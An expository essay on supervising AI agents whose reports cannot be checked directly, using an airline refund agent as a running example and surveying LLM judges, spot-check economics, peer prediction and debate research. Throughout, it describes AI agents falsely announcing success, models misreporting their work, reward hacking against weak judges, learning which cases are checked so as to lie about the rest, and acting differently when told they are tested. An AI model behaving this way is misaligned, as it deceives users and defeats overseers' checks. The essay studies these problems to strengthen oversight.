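Dorner and colleagues measured the savings in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they graded each model against another model's answers instead of the official ones. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot replies with those of experts. The best possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often much smaller. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it still stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. These are 2024 models, but the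 theorem also applies to newer ones.

The limit is higher if the judge is better than the system. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, prediction-powered inference can reach a factor of at most 2/ε. The better judge in the earlier example was wrong about 8% of outputs when 16% were false, so the limit was 4, but the factor achieved was only 1.8.

For refund announcements, a judge without the ledger will probably not meet this condition. If 93% of apparent successes are true, as in Advani's runs, the judge has to be more than 93% accurate to meet it. Measuring the error rate to within one point takes 2,500 look-ups, and a less accurate judge can at best halve that to 1,250.

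### When the record holder can only rule answers out

Sometimes nobody can supply the full answer, but several people can each supply part of it. Suppose a refund can get stuck in any of four systems, each run by a different company, and an AI system says which one is responsible. Each company knows only whether the fault was its own.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure accuracy from such replies. For each case, the evaluator picks one of the K possible answers at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. A "yes" gives the true answer, while a "no" gives a complementary label, which only rules out that answer.

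Let q be the share of "no" cases in which the AI system did not choose the answer that was ruled out. A wrong choice has one chance in K − 1 of being the one ruled out, so the system's accuracy A is on average

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If the AI system avoids the excluded company in 95% of the "no" cases, its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

Each "no" contains less information than a full answer, so the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A "no" answers to match the precision of one full answer, or about 3.4 in this example. The number becomes impractically large when there are many options and accuracy is low. When Yin and colleagues asked a model to assign Japanese financial reports to 16 industries, it was right about a fifth of the time, so matching one full answer would take around 70 "no" answers.

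Combining both kinds of label gives a more precise estimate. On four-option medical exam questions, 300 full answers gave a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and 300 exclusions gave 2.7. Adding about 900 exclusions to the 300 full answers reduced the standard error to 1.1. But Yin and colleagues generated these labels from answers they already had, so the test does not measure how often real specialists would be wrong or unsure.

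The method works only if the supervisor chooses at random which company to ask. If the supervisor always asks the most cooperative company, and the AI system never blames that company, q and the estimated accuracy are both 100%, even if every diagnosis is wrong. The method also needs a fixed list of options with exactly one correct answer.

### A method that uses no true answers

In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2025) proposes the No-Data Algorithm, which is meant to establish whether a judge is trustworthy without any labelled cases. It borrows from cryptographic protocols in which one party convinces another that it knows a secret. For each item, it works as follows:

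1. The judge and a verifier receive the item and a rubric, which is a list of criteria. The judge claims to know how the criteria determine the label.
2. The judge supplies a second item that it considers equivalent to the first, along with a label.
3. The verifier randomly chooses one of two challenges. It either checks whether parts of the second item match the first on each criterion, or whether the two items get the same overall results on the rubric.
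4. If the judge fails, the algorithm records a failure and may reverse the label. Otherwise they play another round.

De Wynter proves that a judge without the necessary knowledge survives r rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, or about 1.6% for three rounds.

In one experiment, GPT-4.1 judged a chatbot's answers in West Frisian, a language with little labelled data. It passed the challenges for about 87% of items with the rubric it was prepared for, but for about 1% with a different rubric, under which its labels were little better than guesses. The success rate separated the two rubrics, but the test did use some true answers, because de Wynter had tuned the prompts on cases with known labels.

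A high success rate does not mean the labels are accurate. In another experiment, on strings of zeros and ones, a simple classifier passed the challenges for every item although only 62% of its labels were correct. On the West Frisian task, about 76% of GPT-4.1's labels were correct.

The algorithm also can't help a supervisor who lacks the ledger. Its proofs assume that applying the rubric to the item is enough to determine the correct label. A refund announcement has no such rubric, because the same message can be true for one passenger and false for another. The supervisor could write a surrogate rubric, such as requiring the message to state an amount and a date, but a judge that applied it perfectly would still pass every false announcement that met it. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure". The algorithm could help test whether a judge understands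 the airline's refund policy, when the transcript contains everything the policy depends on. The supervisor still needs look-ups to find out how many of the refunds were paid.

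## Can occasional checks or comparison with other answers keep a system truthful?

Look-ups can measure how many of an agent's announcements are false. They can also make false announcements rarer if the agent loses something each time a look-up exposes one.

Suppose the airline's agent has failed to pay a refund. If it admits this, it earns 0. If it announces that the refund is done, it earns 1 when nobody checks and loses 9 when someone does. If the airline checks with probability p, the false announcement is worth on average

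(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p.

This is zero at p = 10%, so above that rate the agent does better by admitting the failure. In general, let g be the gain from a false announcement that goes unnoticed, L the loss from one that a check exposes, and d the chance that a check recognises a false announcement. The threshold is then

p = g / (d(g + L)).

| Penalty (for a gain of 1) | Threshold if checks never miss | Threshold if checks miss half |
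|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

If a check catches fewer than one in ten false announcements, a penalty of 9 won't deter the agent even if the airline checks every case. A ledger look-up will rarely miss a false announcement. An LLM judge that reads only the transcript will miss more, and an agent that learns which wording convinces the judge can make it miss even more.

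The 10% threshold applies only to an agent that knows the refund failed. An agent that isn't sure may still gain by guessing. If it thinks the refund went out with probability q, announcing the refund has an expected value of 1 − 10p(1 − q), because a true announcement earns 1 whether or not anyone checks. At a check rate of 20%, the agent gains by announcing any refund it thinks is more than 50% likely to have gone out. Even if the airline checks every announcement, the agent gains whenever it is more than 90% sure. A check rate just high enough to stop lies therefore deters almost no careless guesses, and false successes like those Advani counted may include both lies and guesses.

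### Which reports to check, and how often

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s as costly state verification, in which one party knows an outcome and the other can learn it only by paying. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, gives the example of a firm that raises money from an investor and alone knows what its project earned. If the repayment depended on the firm's unchecked word, the firm would report whatever earnings led to the smallest payment. The repayment must therefore be the same whenever the investor doesn't audit. Under the best such contract, the firm pays a fixed sum if it earned enough. If it earned less, it is audited and pays less. This resembles ordinary debt, with the audit corresponding to bankruptcy.

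The investor audits only when the firm claims to owe less than the fixed sum. The airline can likewise limit its look-ups to cases where the agent reports success, as long as the agent gains nothing by admitting a failure.

Townsend's model assumes that an audit reveals the truth without error, that both parties know in advance how likely each level of earnings is, and that they keep to the contract. In its main version, a report of low earnings always leads to an audit. Townsend then uses an example with two levels of earnings to show that random audits can be better for both parties. A firm caught hiding high earnings can lose everything, so the audit rate can fall somewhat before lying becomes worthwhile. If the punishment for lying has no limit, the rate can apparently fall almost to zero.

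In 1989, Mookherjee and Png showed that a government that can observe people's incomes only at a cost should, in very general circumstances, audit some tax reports at random and reward the taxpayers it finds to be truthful. If the airline checks admissions of failure as often as announcements of success, at a rate of p, and gives the agent a reward of 10 for each admission that proves true, an honest admission is worth 10p and a lie 1 − 10p, so the threshold falls from 10% to 5%. But the airline then has to check the admissions too. At a check rate of 5%, an admitted failure is also worth 0.5, half as much as a real refund, which might encourage an agent to fail on purpose when it finds the work difficult.

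### Why the inspector has to commit

These results assume that the inspector checks as often as promised. But if the threat of checks works, the checks find nothing and still cost money. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that once the other party has reported, a costly audit is no longer in the inspector's interest. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether an inspector is following a random policy or making a serious effort.

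An inspection game describes what happens without a binding promise to check. Suppose a look-up costs the airline 1 and catching a false announcement saves it 20. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of announcements are false. If fewer are false, the airline stops checking, and liars benefit again. If more are false, it checks every announcement, and lying no longer benefits them. In equilibrium, 5% of announcements are false, the airline checks 10% of all announcements, and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

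In this equilibrium, the airline loses an average of 1 per announcement whether or not it checks, because a look-up costs 1 and skipping it carries a 5% chance of losing 20. If the airline could commit to checking slightly more than 10% of announcements, the agent would stop lying and the airline would lose only about 0.1 per announcement.

A harsher penalty does not help an airline that can't commit in advance to how often it will check. If the penalty rises from 9 to 99, the airline checks 1% of announcements instead of 10%, and 5% are still false. The false share depends on how common false announcements must be for a look-up to be worthwhile to the airline, and the penalty doesn't change that.

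Richer models give somewhat different results. In Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997), the inspecting party also decides how much the other party should produce, and it audits more often when it cannot commit than when it can. Di Porto applied a strategic auditing game to Italian tax data to estimate how much the lack of commitment costs. The model also estimated tax evasion from non-random audits alone, which is possible only with assumptions about how taxpayers and auditors respond to each other.

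One way to commit is to let someone else do the checking. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as with full commitment by delegating its audit policy to a manager paid according to publicly observable totals. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, delegation can fail because the authority sees only how many offenders its inspector catches. An inspector who makes 100 checks when 5% of people are cheating catches five, and so does one who makes 10 checks when half are cheating. When the totals are the same, the authority can only get the inspector to do the smaller number of checks. Heavier punishment can then reduce deterrence.

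An airline could instead have a program pick announcements at random and look them up. The supervisor would no longer decide whether each look-up was worth the money, but could still switch the program off after a few months without a false announcement.

### Scoring answers against other answers

Spot checks require at least occasional access to the truth. Peer prediction is designed to work without that access, by scoring an answer by how well it predicts someone else's answer to the same question.

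Suppose two students each grade the same essays as good or bad. Half of the essays are good, and a student who reads carefully grades 70% of them correctly. These figures come from an example in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018). Two careful students agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the essays. Their grades for two different essays match only 50% of the time, by chance. If a student's score is the first rate minus the second, each careful student scores 0.08.

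If the second student is careful and honest, the first can't score higher than this. Random grades score 0, and deliberately reversed grades score −0.08. If both students call every essay good, they also score 0, because they agree 100% of the time whether they are grading the same essay or different ones. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing which essays are really good.

Comparing judges' answers can only bring out information that the judges have. Two judges who have read only the same refund announcement have no private knowledge of the ledger to reveal.

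### When everyone can agree on something easier

The two students could also skip the reading and call every long essay good and the rest bad. If half of the essays are long, they agree on every essay and score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than six times their score from reading.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem affects every scoring rule that uses only the parties' reports and works without advance knowledge of how the answers are distributed. For any such rule, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting a shared cue that is easy to observe, such as an answer's length, than by reporting the truth, because the reports alone don't show whether they describe quality or length.

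One remedy is to combine peer prediction with spot checks, but Gao and colleagues show that this requires more checks than spot checks alone for all the rules of this kind that they knew of. The essay example shows why. Suppose careful reading takes a student effort equivalent to losing 0.02 points, and a teaching assistant who is always right checks a share p of the essays. On those essays, a student's score is their rate of agreement with the assistant minus the rate expected by chance. A careful student scores 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and a student who judges by length scores 0 if length is unrelated to quality.

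- With spot checks alone, students receive a fixed amount for every unchecked essay. Careful reading pays if 0.2p > 0.02, so the assistant has to check 10% of the essays. This holds whatever the other students do.
- With peer prediction on the unchecked essays, careful students earn 0.2p + 0.08(1 − p) − 0.02, and students who all go by length earn 0.5(1 − p). Careful reading pays better only if the assistant checks 71% of the essays.

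Below 71%, a student who expects the others to read carefully should still read carefully too. But the students would all be better off if they agreed to judge by length, and the peer scores reward them for doing so. Gao and colleagues also report that spot checks with a fixed reward for unchecked work performed well over three years in a large class.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) that this result depends on its assumptions about pay. Gao and colleagues fix the reward for each checked task and add up the rewards across tasks. If the reward for a checked essay were ten times as large, checking 1% would be enough in the example above, so the required rate means little without the size of the reward. Xu and colleagues instead simulated 50 workers who competed for payments based on their rank. At a moderate level of effort, scoring agreement motivated the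 workers better than checking 60% of their tasks would have.

However, the simulated workers always reported what they saw, and those who put in less effort made more independent random errors. They had no easy cue, such as essay length, to agree on. Xu and colleagues accept that such cues could still be a very strong objection in practice. Their example is people who label language models' answers and find it easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. This resembles Advani's tests, in which LLM judges trusted confident agents.

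Kong and Schoenebeck propose a way to reward answers that are harder to reach. In their example, most people asked which US state is closest to Africa guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this can also predict that others will say Florida, whereas someone who guesses Florida has no reason to predict Maine. Their method therefore pays people for predicting what less informed people will say, as well as for their own answers. The organiser must know which kinds of information are harder to get, or learn this from many similar tasks.

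### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction on language models in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. For each question:

1. Several models, the participants, write answers.
2. Another model, which the researchers call the expert but which can be very weak, estimates how likely one participant's answer is.
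3. The expert makes the estimate again after reading a second participant's answer.
4. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of the estimated probability. The researchers repeat this for all pairs of participants.

An answer can score well without matching the other answer. For example, a correct solution to a tricky problem may help the expert predict where someone else will go wrong.

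In the training experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer those with higher peer-prediction scores. The second step restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge to choose the preferred answers worked less well. The questions covered subjects such as mathematics, science and law, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Because the model had known many of the answers before its deceptive training, the result shows that peer scores can make a model use its knowledge again, but it does not show that they can supply facts the model never had.

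Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest models from deceptive ones. They used participants with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters and prompted some copies to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participant was more than 100 times as large as the expert. The researchers suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more. They found a similar pattern with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback.

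The scores are much less reliable for single answers. Across 36 pairings of smaller experts and participants, the honest copy scored higher than the deceptive one on between 44% and 81% of questions, where 50% is chance. The scores also tracked accuracy more closely in mathematics and physics than in subjects that depend on factual knowledge. On general knowledge, models tended to score higher in areas where they were less accurate. Whether a refund went out is also a question of fact, which reasoning alone cannot answer.

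### Do these results answer the objection?

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same expectations, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, and this equilibrium gives at least as much reward as any other. But their proof assumes that each participant has a single private answer, which it can report or distort. Gao and colleagues objected to this assumption because real participants can also see cues that take little effort to observe.

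The experiments don't settle the matter either. The deceptive models followed instructions to deceive and weren't looking for a cue that would raise their scores. In the training experiment, the researchers had collected and scored the answers beforehand, so the model couldn't try new ways of agreeing with the others.

Another test used four participants, up to three of them deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher. The proofs do not cover groups that cooperate to deceive. In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse to prevent such cooperation, but they call this a heuristic, not a robust solution.

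Diversity among language models is hard to get because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when the models came from different companies.

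Models agree on some wrong answers because those answers are more tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for that and still found more agreement than chance among 38 models on ten sets of benchmarks. They measured how differently the models write by testing how much one model's text helps to compress another's. The most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. An evaluator who wants independent opinions should therefore choose models whose outputs differ, not just models from different companies, though this only reduces the problem.

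Shared mistakes also limit what an evaluator can learn from a vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but an evaluator couldn't tell which one from the vote. Confidence may not help much either, since *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident mistakes, though from only 46 questions.

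Models that share a mistake can get high peer scores without colluding or lying, because their honest answers match. Peer prediction therefore doesn't solve the airline's problem. If several LLM judges treat a confident message as evidence that a refund was paid, they will agree with each other and be wrong about the same passengers.

### When the checked party is a model in training

The economic models describe someone who understands the threat of a penalty and acts on it. Training changes an AI model through the rewards it receives, so a penalty that never occurs has no training effect. An AI model that reasons about how to get a high score might respond to an announced penalty, but developers can't count on this.

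Very rare checks with very large penalties are less useful in training than Townsend's result suggests. With a penalty of 9 and a check rate of 11%, a false announcement lowers the model's reward by 0.1 on average, the same as with a penalty of 99 and a check rate of 1.1%. But if the model makes 100 false announcements in one round of training, checks at 11% will almost certainly catch some, while checks at 1.1% have a 33% chance of catching none, in which case that round rewards lying. Rewards also vary much more at the lower check rate, so developers would need about 11 times as many examples to estimate the average loss equally well.

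Developers can avoid this problem in a simulated airline, where they hold the whole database and can check every announcement. They mainly need to sample when they train on real conversations and have to pay for each look-up.

What the checks penalise also matters. If they penalise only a false "done", the model may learn to write "I've submitted your refund" and leave out that the payment failed, like the agents on OverclaimBench that didn't mention the gaps in their reviews. Rewarding admissions, as OpenAI did after o3's false claims, addresses this more directly, though its later models still misled readers.

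A model may also learn which cases the developers check. Suppose refunds above $500 make up 10% of announcements, and the airline checks all of those and no others. The overall check rate is 10%, but a model that learns this pattern can lie about every smaller refund without penalty. The check rate has to be above the threshold in every group of cases that the model can tell apart. Choosing cases at random after the model has answered achieves this, because nothing the model sees before answering depends on which cases are chosen.

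Training and actual use are the hardest groups to treat alike. In peralice's tests, Claude Fable 5.2 took fewer forbidden shortcuts when told that it was being tested. This doesn't show that Fable 5.2 learned the difference from checks in training. But if a model can tell when it is dealing with real passengers, checking every announcement in a simulation may teach it to be honest only in the simulation. The airline would also have to check some real announcements and use the results in later training.

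## Can AI systems that see the records inform a judge who does not?

Suppose an airline passenger wants to know whether her $686 refund went out. She can't find out by comparing the opinions of models that lack the ledger, but two AI systems that can read it could argue the question before her, one claiming that the refund went out and the other that it didn't. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Each debater earns a reward for convincing the judge, here the passenger, so a false claim is risky if the opponent can expose it. The method relies on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

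Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In most experiments they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it does no better than chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. The passenger is in that position too, although an agent in real use is right far more than half the time.

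### Reading tests with a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story. The judge had only the question, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments, and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The story stands in for the records, because it contains the answer and the judge can't open it. General knowledge doesn't help with invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge began within five percentage points of 50% confidence.

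The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, although they saw only 3.5% of the story in an average debate. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

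Debate had no advantage when the debaters were GPT-4. Its arguments included few quotes and repeated the same points, and it was poor at deceiving judges. Judges were more accurate when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. For each argument, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts and kept the one a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 human judges and, after a trial period, kept 21 based on how much they agreed with each other and the quality of their explanations.

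| Debaters | Judges | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The judge became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This difference matters because training on a judge's verdicts rewards persuasion. The result for consultants, where the judge has only one adviser, fits Lang and colleagues' theory, in which training favours whatever looks best to the evaluator.

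Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task they tried. Judges did better with debate than alone mostly on tasks where an article was hidden from them, and on those tasks every judge did best when given the article.

So debaters may help mainly by finding the relevant evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) makes the same point about the hidden-text results. This is a limitation if debate is meant to help people judge reasoning they can't follow, but it is less of a limitation for the passenger, because what she lacks is evidence.

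### How the earlier findings have fared

With human judges, debate has continued to do better than consultancy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o advisers, which had reference sources to cite, argued about factual claims such as how well cloth masks work. The judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy. About half of the judges who started with the right answer changed their minds when a consultant argued for the wrong side.

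Carro and colleagues tested debaters who had no text hidden from the judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and did not improve with consultancy. The gain from debate is large partly because the researchers made sure that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The final 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Results with language models as judges are much less consistent. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from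 wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's response. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after seeing the critic's response.

Debaters who can read the ledger meet the first of these conditions easily, since they know something the judge doesn't. The second is harder to meet, because a judge without the ledger has nothing to check their claims against.

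Long exchanges seem unnecessary. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' tests, and neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found that extra rounds made debate judges more accurate. An airline might therefore need only one challenge to each claim, much like the objection AIDA's Adversary raises.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, used the hidden stories again but optimised debaters more heavily than the early experiments had. Over 20 generations, they repeatedly discarded the less persuasive half of a set of debating instructions and had a language model write variations on the rest. More persuasive instructions again led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89. But that figure comes from a run with ten questions, and it appears to include a group of instructions that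 the researchers deliberately kept bad, which would strengthen the correlation. In another run, instructions based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Still heavier optimisation may therefore make debaters more persuasive without making verdicts more accurate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the verdicts of a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or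 not the solution was right.

### A narrow window on the record

In the hidden-story experiments, software compared each quotation with the story and told the judge whether it matched. The judge couldn't open the story, but could rely completely on the few quoted lines that matched.

Khan and colleagues tested how much these checked quotations contributed. Without the quotations, judges were less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because a system defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. With only the quotations, judges did better than with both quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues warn that without checked evidence, a dishonest debater could invent an entire alternative story. Checking also helps only if the judge heeds the result, and some of the LLM judges in the study believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

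Suppose the ledger shows that the airline submitted the $686 refund at 14:02 and that the payment system rejected it at 14:07. What the passenger can learn depends on how many AI systems argue and whether software checks their quotations.

- **One system, no checks.** The system tells her that the ledger shows a refund. She has only its word.
- **Two systems, no checks.** The second system tells her about the rejection, and the first denies that there was one. Both could write exactly the same messages if the rejection had never happened, and by Mahran's lemma her verdict would then have to be the same.
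- **One system, checked quotations.** The system quotes the 14:02 entry and stops. The quotation is genuine, so she believes wrongly that she has been paid.
- **Two systems, checked quotations.** The second system quotes the 14:07 entry, which can't pass the check unless it exists. If the airline had later paid the refund to another card, the first system could quote that entry in reply.

The check shows that an entry exists, and the opponent has a reason to supply whatever the first system left out.

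If the airline never submitted the refund, the second system has no rejection to quote. But the first system has no payment to quote either, which is evidence that the refund is missing. As with an empty search of security logs, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the search finds entries that exist. Suppose 70 of 1,000 refund announcements are false, and the system arguing "paid" finds and quotes the entry for 95% of real payments. It will then quote nothing for the 70 missing refunds and about 47 real payments, so when it quotes nothing, there is a 60% chance that the refund is missing. If it finds 99% of real payments, the chance rises to 88%.

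If an airline can connect two debaters to its ledger, it can instead connect a program that looks up the refund, which would be simpler and probably more accurate. Debate is more useful when the record is too long for the judge to read, when someone has to work out which parts matter, or when the judge is allowed to see only a few lines of the file.

### When one test is enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use a mathematical model to explain why a judge who can check only one fact can still deter lying. In the model, the debaters know every fact about the world and take turns revealing one fact each. The judge can test any single fact per debate. If a debater lies about a fact, the opponent can point to the lie, and the judge can test it and penalise the liar. A debater therefore gains nothing by lying about a single fact.

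Kovařík and Carey then assume that debaters state only true facts and ask whether the right answer wins. It does if each debater has at least as many turns as there are facts the answer depends on, because either debater can then reveal them all. If each has one turn too few, the judge's final belief can be as wrong as possible.

A refund depends on one or two entries, so a short debate should be enough. A benefit claim may depend on many. Suppose a claim is valid only if the claimant's income stayed below a limit in each of 12 fortnights, and the judge initially thinks each fortnight is, independently, as likely to pass as to fail. The system defending the claim has five turns and uses them to show that income was below the limit in five fortnights. With seven fortnights still unseen, the judge gives the claim a (1/2)⁷ chance of being valid, or less than 1%, even though it is valid and nobody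 has lied.

This happens because the judge in the model ignores how the debaters choose their evidence. A judge who noticed that the opponent could see all 12 fortnights but never produced one above the limit would conclude that the claim was probably valid.

Other debates go wrong because each new entry reverses the answer. If a ledger contains a refund, a reversal, a second refund and a second reversal, the judge may side with whichever system spoke last. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the opponent several turns to explain away. The model suggests that if the debaters' speaking order greatly affects who wins, the result is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. An evaluator can test for this without opening the ledger.

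### Flaws that neither side can find

Even debaters with the complete record may be unable to say where a long argument goes wrong. In 2020, Barnes called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose a system defends a company's accounts with a 200-step argument, and one step is wrong. Its opponent has good reason to think the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step. If the opponent picks a step at random for the judge to test, that step will be sound 199 times out of 200. The opponent can insist there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Questioning the first system may not help, because it may not know where the mistake is.

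In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a theoretical remedy called prover-estimator debate. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the exact flaw. An ordinary program can more easily check many records, for example by recalculating 200 sums. The problem remains for steps that require judgement, such as deciding whether a payment from a relative counts as income.

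### Misleading quotations and faulty feeds

A genuine quotation can still mislead, as the 14:02 entry did. An opponent can correct the false impression only by finding the missing entry and using it well. In Michael and colleagues' study, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Software could reduce this risk by showing every entry for the booking whenever a debater quotes one.

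The judge also has to understand the conflict. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that LLM judges underuse a "conflicting evidence" verdict, even when their instructions offer it for cherry-picking.

An opponent can't correct an error that both debaters share. Suppose both read a copy of the ledger that the airline updates overnight, so the rejection isn't in it yet. The system arguing "unpaid" has no entry to quote. The software confirms the 14:02 entry because it checks quotations against the same copy. Kovařík and Carey mention debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension of their model but don't analyse them.

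The airline could give one debater a feed from its own ledger and the other a feed from the card processor's records, so that an error in one might show up as a disagreement. It could also check quotations against the original record. Cryptographic proof of where a record came from would expose a tampered copy, but not a mistake in the original. Random look-ups with the processor would show how often both feeds are wrong at once.

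### Judges who expect the system to be right

Judges may also defer to a system because it is usually correct. In part of their 2024 analysis, Kenton and colleagues looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which was correct 88% of the time on the hidden-text tasks. Judges who heard only this consultant were more accurate overall than judges who also heard an opponent, because they usually agreed with it. But when the consultant was wrong, the judges who heard an opponent noticed far more often.

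The airline faces the same trade-off. If 70 of 1,000 announcements are false, a judge who approves everything makes 70 errors. A judge in a debate might catch 40 of the false announcements, miss the other 30 and wrongly reject 45 true ones, which makes 75 errors. The airline should still prefer the second judge if a rejection only leads to a quick look-up, because 40 fewer passengers would wait for money that isn't coming.

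*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that doing more research doesn't necessarily stop people from deferring to an AI. In one experiment, 106 freelancers received questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. After checking online, they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. In an earlier experiment with a different model, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people using it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read a short argument for each side were right 73% of the time. These tests used simpler forms of help than full debates.

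Recchia and colleagues suggest that a judge should ideally begin with no opinion and not know which answer the system prefers. An airline can do this by asking the judge "Did a refund go out?" without mentioning what its agent said. It can also check the records when the judge is uncertain. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts in which human judges were at least 75% confident, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

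### Questions that no quotation settles

In the hidden-story tests, Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences. Judges still reached 84% accuracy by combining several pieces of evidence. However, the stories contained the answers, and Khan and colleagues doubt that the method will work as well when the evidence is spread over a whole scientific literature or when a model knows something it can't cite.

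In Michigan, a wage file could show that a claimant's report was wrong, but not that the claimant had lied. Two debaters could both quote that file accurately, and neither would have evidence of intent. If the judge has to choose between "fraud" and "honest mistake", the more persuasive debater may win. The judge therefore also needs to be able to find that the records don't settle the question and that somebody has to ask the claimant.

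## Can the record holder confirm an output without opening the records?

A debate over the airline's $686 refund works only if the debaters can read the ledger. If a card processor keeps that ledger, the airline may be unable to give the debaters access. But the processor can answer a narrow question, such as whether it refunded $686 to a particular card, without letting anyone search its records.

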